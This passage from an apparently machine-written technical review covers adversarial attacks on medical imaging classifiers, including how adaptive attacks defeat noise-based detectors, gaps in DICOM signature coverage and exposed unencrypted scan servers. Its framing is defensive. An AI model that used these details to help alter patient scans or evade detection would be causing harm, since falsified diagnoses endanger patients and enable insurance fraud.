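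The study tested three network designs on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. With noise of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the detector caught 94.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. The study concluded that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the detector, because an attack that survives noise is hard to make.

The experiments don't test that conclusion. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method, projected gradient descent and DeepFool, and they stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. The resulting images lie just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can push them back. In an invented example, a classifier's output runs from 0 for healthy to 1 for diseased, and a diseased scan starts at 0.95. An attack that stops at 0.48 may return to 0.90 when noise is added, and the detector flags this shift of 0.42. An attack that continues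 to 0.01 might return only to 0.03, a shift of 0.02. Sharma and Chen beat feature squeezing by letting attacks go further in the same way. Athalye and colleagues designed their method of averaging gradients over random draws for defences that use noise.

The results also vary with the patient. For one network on chest X-rays, with a threshold chosen by hand, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska give separate figures for scans that the classifier had got confidently right. Subtracting these from the figures for all correctly classified scans gives the rates for the less certain ones:

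| Scans the classifier got right | Number | Attacks detected | Clean scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (output within 0.2 of the right answer) | 429 | 98.0% | 1.8% |
| Less certain | 128 | 80% | 7% |

The detector does worst on the borderline images that Finlayson and colleagues expected attackers to choose, even when the attack is not designed to evade it.

### What counts as a correct answer on a chest X-ray

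All of these figures depend on what counts as a correct diagnosis, which is less obvious for a chest X-ray than the correct label is for a photograph of a truck. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies from 2018 to 2021. Every study used a single set of chest X-rays, nine reduced the task to two classes, and only two tested strong defences.

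One difficulty is that patients often have several conditions at once. If an X-ray shows fluid, a collapsed area and an enlarged heart, and an attack moves the enlarged heart from first place to second in the classifier's ranking, the answer is still useful. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that compares the k most probable labels:

accuracy(k) = (number of labels in both the true top k and the predicted top k) / k

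If two of the three predicted labels are among the three true ones, the X-ray scores 2/3. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. The definition doesn't specify how to break ties, which matters because labels in these datasets are mostly "present" or "absent", so a patient with one condition has no natural second or third label.

They used 25 steps of projected gradient descent, at a budget of 1/255, to attack networks of the same design trained on different collections of X-rays. These are four of the six, all tested on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The last column gives the lowest top-1 accuracy on adversarial examples made on another network.

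| Training data | Top-1, own gradients | Top-3, own gradients | Top-1, another network's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 21.41% | 15.66% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 6.28% | 1.31% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 34.94% | 9.00% |
| All three combined | 4.78% | 32.12% | 2.25% |

The NIH network is the most robust by the top-1 measure and the PadChest network by the top-3 measure. Robustness depends just as much on the test images. The NIH network's top-1 accuracy was 34.38% on CheXpert X-rays and 3.31% on PadChest X-rays.

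These results may reflect a weak attack, though Ghamizi and colleagues take them as evidence that earlier reports of 100% attack success were far from true. The last column shows that examples from elsewhere did more damage to the CheXpert and combined networks than an attack with full access did, which is a standard sign of a failing attack. Top-1 accuracy also rose from 3.84% to 8.06% when the budget grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255, and Ghamizi and colleagues concede that 25 steps may have been too few. Their tables give no clean accuracy by the same measure, so it is hard to tell a robust network from one that seldom ranked the right label first even without an attack.

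A second attack supports this doubt. Ghamizi and colleagues counted how often each pair of conditions occurs together in the NIH data, then targeted labels that rarely accompany the original one. For instance, doctors often record infiltration with atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) but seldom with pneumothorax (air around the lung). This attack lowered the NIH network's top-1 accuracy from 13.78% to 2.69%, and the combined network's top-3 accuracy from 32.12% to 11.12%. An attack that allows any wrong label should do at least as well as one restricted to certain labels, so if the budget was the same, the first attack had missed many examples.

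Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about a network's robustness. Under the second attack, a network trained on X-rays from the Radiological Society of North America had the smallest average error in predicted probabilities among the six networks, which would make it the most robust, but its top-1 and top-3 accuracy were both 0%.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on how the tester scores uncertain labels. CheXpert, for example, marks each condition as present, absent or uncertain. Suppose a network under attack gives the right answer on 400 of 800 X-rays with definite labels, and answers "present" on 150 of 200 uncertain ones. Its robust accuracy is 50% if the tester leaves out the uncertain cases, 55% if they count as present and 45% if they count as absent. Many reported improvements from defences are smaller than this 10-point range.

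An attack can also change the correct diagnosis, in which case the classifier is right to change its prediction. This is unlikely when each pixel can change by only one grey level, but newer attacks can redraw parts of the image. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used an image-generating model to alter X-rays and asked a clinician whether the diagnosis had changed. In many cases, the classifier's prediction changed even though the clinician judged that the diagnosis had not. None of the defences in the study restored the classifier's original performance. The strongest was adversarial training with 75% altered images, which gave an AUC of 0.54 against this attack, barely better than guessing, and between 0.58 and 0.60 against three others.

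## Signed files, adversarial training and other protection for scans

To fool a diagnostic model, an attacker has to get an altered scan to it. An online photo service accepts uploads from anyone, but in a hospital the scanner creates the file and sends it to the PACS, the system that stores and distributes scans. Levy and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a hospital can protect the file all the way from the scanner to the model.

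### Who could alter a scan

An intruder can reach the PACS over the internet, through the hospital's Wi-Fi or by connecting a device on site. Someone between a scanner and the archive can alter that scanner's new scans, and someone inside the archive can alter all stored scans. If the model analyses each scan on arrival, changing the stored copy later does not affect the model's diagnosis.

In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for computers that exchange scans in DICOM format. After removing decoys and other false results, they found 3,979 that accepted connections without encryption or a login. For ethical reasons they sent only a harmless test command, so they did not prove that a stranger could replace an image, but they expect most of these systems to accept DICOM's command for storing files.

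Radiographers, IT administrators and manufacturers' engineers already have lawful access to scans. Others have a financial motive. A clinic could alter its own scans to justify treatment it bills for, and a patient could alter a scan to support an insurance claim.

These people differ in what they can learn about the model. An engineer who maintains the model, or an intruder who reaches its server, may be able to copy its parameters and preprocessing code. Levy and colleagues point out that an attacker could also buy the product and extract the model. A radiographer usually sees only the outputs. A patient, or a clinic dealing with an insurer's model, would probably have to build the attack on a substitute model. Preprocessing is hard to keep secret, because display windows are fairly standard and Sitawarin and colleagues could identify crops and resizing with tens or hundreds of queries.

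There seems to be no public record of anyone changing a real patient's diagnosis with an adversarial perturbation. Levy and colleagues call such attacks achievable, but their evidence consists of record thefts and demonstrations of access to hospital networks. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a wrong answer caused by an attack looks like an ordinary error. But an intruder who can replace a scan may have easier options than a perturbation, such as substituting another patient's scan or editing the model's report.

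### How a scanner signs a file

A digital signature lets the recipient check whether a file has changed. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) sets out how to create one for a scan. With a check before the model runs, as Levy and colleagues recommend, the process would be:

1. The scanner computes a hash of the pixel values and selected header fields. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any amount of data into a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel by one grey level gives a completely different number.
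2. The scanner signs the hash with its private key. It stores the signature in the file's header, along with a certificate that contains the matching public key.
3. The computer that runs the model recomputes the hash from the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it. It also checks that the certificate belongs to one of the hospital's scanners, because an attacker could otherwise sign with a key of their own.
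4. If both checks succeed, the model analyses the scan. If either fails, the software withholds the scan and alerts someone.

A signature check is equally reliable against changes of any size, from one grey level to a redrawn tumour, and it doesn't remove any detail from the image. The classifier's gradient doesn't help the attacker, who would have to forge a signature or find a different file with the same hash.

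The current edition of the standard still permits MD5 and SHA-1, older hash functions for which researchers have built pairs of different files with the same hash. Such pairs could help someone who controls a file's content before it is signed, but they are little help to an intruder who finds a file already signed. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, proposes new signature profiles without these functions.

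The signature protects only the fields the scanner includes in the hash. The draft's minimum list for scanners covers the pixels, the equipment details and the identifiers of the image and study, but not the patient's name. For a conventional CT image, it also seems to omit the display window and the values that convert stored numbers to Hounsfield units. If the model's software reads these from the file, an attacker could alter the picture the model receives without changing a signed field. The draft lets scanners sign extra fields, and hospitals should ask for these.

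Ordinary processing can also invalidate a signature, for example when an archive changes how it writes numbers in the header. Under DICOM's basic rules, the archive then removes the old signature and adds its own for the data it could verify. The hospital then relies on the archive's key instead of the scanner's. A stricter option in DICOM requires the archive to pass on every value bit for bit, which preserves the original signature.

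### Which attackers a signature stops

The table assumes that the scanner signs every field the model uses and that the model's software rejects unsigned files.

| Attacker | When they alter the scan | Does the check expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder in the network or archive | After signing | Yes |
| Employee with access to files but no key | After signing | Yes |
| Intruder who controls the scanner | Before signing | No |
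| Engineer or administrator with the key | Before or after, then signs again | No |
| Clinic that controls its own scanner and key | Before or after, then signs again | No |
| Patient who edits a copy of a signed scan | After signing | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues write in their draft that service or installation engineers typically set up the scanner's private key, so a hospital has to trust them or keep the key in hardware that prevents copying. Even with such hardware, someone who controls the scanner could have it sign an altered image. An insurer has a similar problem with a dishonest clinic, because a valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since the clinic's equipment signed it. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) likewise notes that signatures preserve a file's integrity and record of custody but are not a check on the image itself.

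A patient might also place something on the skin before a photograph, like the adversarial stickers that Finlayson and colleagues tested. The camera would then sign an accurate photograph of skin that had been altered to mislead the classifier.

*Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) notes that where a hospital uses both signed and unsigned images, an attacker can delete the digital signature from an altered one. Watermarks hidden in the pixels are harder to remove, but they degrade the image, and a network might learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

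### How widely hospitals use signatures

DICOM has included signatures since 2001, but there seems to be no recent count of how many hospitals use them. Eichelberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most scanners did not support them. An expert quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* says hospitals cannot use most of the standard's security features because manufacturers have not implemented them. Signing remains optional in the 2026 draft of the standard.

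Internet scans suggest that even basic protection is often missing, though they measure encryption and logins rather than signatures. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves found 3,627 exposed servers in late 2025, only five of which used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM connections. Exposed servers are probably among the worst-run, so these figures do not describe hospitals in general.

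For scanners that cannot sign images, Eichelberg and colleagues describe a workaround in which a small computer beside the scanner signs each image before forwarding it to the archive. Only the short connection between the scanner and that computer is left unprotected. Hospitals can also check which signature profiles a product supports before buying it, because DICOM's *Conformance* (2026) has manufacturers list them.

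Old scans are harder to protect. Signatures typically last a few years, because certificates expire and faster computers make old algorithms easier to break. Re-signing a large archive is impractical, according to Eichelberg and colleagues. Certified timestamps can extend a signature's life, but they may need renewing too. This matters when a model compares a new scan with one from ten years ago.

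### What adversarial training gains and costs

Adversarial training is useful where signatures fail, because it does not depend on when the attacker altered the scan or who holds the key. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested it on five sets of medical images, including CT, ultrasound and chest X-rays. They trained each network to minimise

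loss = CE( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image x with its correct label y. The second term, weighted by β = 5, measures how much the predicted probabilities f change when an attack adds δ to the image. Feature squeezing also compares predictions, but it uses the difference to flag adversarial images, whereas this term is used to train the network.

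Against AutoAttack, the set of attacks behind the public ranking for photographs, networks with ordinary training had a balanced accuracy of 0.04% or less at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Adversarially trained networks scored between 57% and 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by between 2 and 12 percentage points. The table shows two of the larger losses, along with accuracy on images with ordinary changes such as blur, noise, JPEG compression and altered contrast.

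| Images | Training | Clean | Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue under a microscope | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue under a microscope | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal OCT | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal OCT | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

The last column also matters for feature squeezing, because a network whose predictions change this easily would tend to cause many false alarms. An adversarially trained network might therefore work better with a squeezing detector, though Mouton and colleagues did not test this.

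Another of their experiments helps to explain the loss on clean images. They attacked each training image until a network gave it a randomly chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the attacked images with those wrong labels. To a person, every image still showed its original class. Yet the new network scored 59.24% on clean tissue images with their correct labels, compared with about 11% for guessing among the nine classes. It can only have learned from the faint patterns the attack added, so similar patterns in real images must carry information about the diagnosis. A defence that stops a network from using such patterns also loses that information, and coarse rounding probably does the same.

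The images in this study were only 32 pixels wide. At that size, a chest X-ray 35 cm across has pixels 11 mm wide, so the results don't cover small nodules or microcalcifications. Balanced accuracy can also hide a loss of sensitivity. With two classes, a five-point fall could mean the network misses ten more of every 100 diseased patients.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, used larger images, including mammograms of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. They trained networks to give consistent predictions on clean, attacked and otherwise altered versions of each image, and report better robustness than six other methods with high accuracy on clean images. But they trained the mammogram network against an attack budget of only 0.15. If this is an L2 distance on a 0-to-1 scale, as their description suggests, spreading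 it evenly over the image changes each pixel by about 0.04 of an 8-bit grey level. Changing every pixel by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of 16, more than 100 times as large.

### What a radiologist can catch

A radiologist is unlikely to notice a change of one or two grey levels, but may notice that the model's answer does not fit the scan. A small perturbation does not alter the visible anatomy, so a large pneumonia can still be seen when the model reports healthy lungs.

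How much a radiologist's review helps depends on how the hospital uses the model. Suppose a radiologist and a model each find 80 of 100 cancers and their errors are independent. Together they would find 96. If an attack makes the model miss all 100, a radiologist who reads every scan without relying on the model still finds 80. If the hospital uses the model to decide which scans nobody needs to read, the attack could hide all 100. Review is also weakest on faint or borderline findings.

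Larger changes can escape review too. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026) found that radiologists had a low detection rate for AI-generated chest X-rays when they reviewed images in isolation. It recommends signatures and records of each image's origin, and warns of insurance fraud. DICOM also lets a doctor sign an image after approving it, but if someone has already altered the image invisibly, the signature will certify the altered version.

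### What regulators ask for

US law requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how they will find and fix security flaws. The agency's non-binding cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices verify that incoming data has not changed in transit or storage, which a signature check does for scans. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, lists model evasion, which covers adversarial examples, among the threats that manufacturers should consider.

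The EU's AI Act is binding and mentions adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples. Many diagnostic products count as high-risk because EU law already requires an outside body to assess them as medical devices.

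These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date should apply to medical devices, since it is meant for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's guidance specifies a perturbation budget, an attack to test against or a minimum robust accuracy. A manufacturer could therefore present a rounding filter tested only against static attacks, and it would be up to the assessor to ask for a test against an adaptive one.
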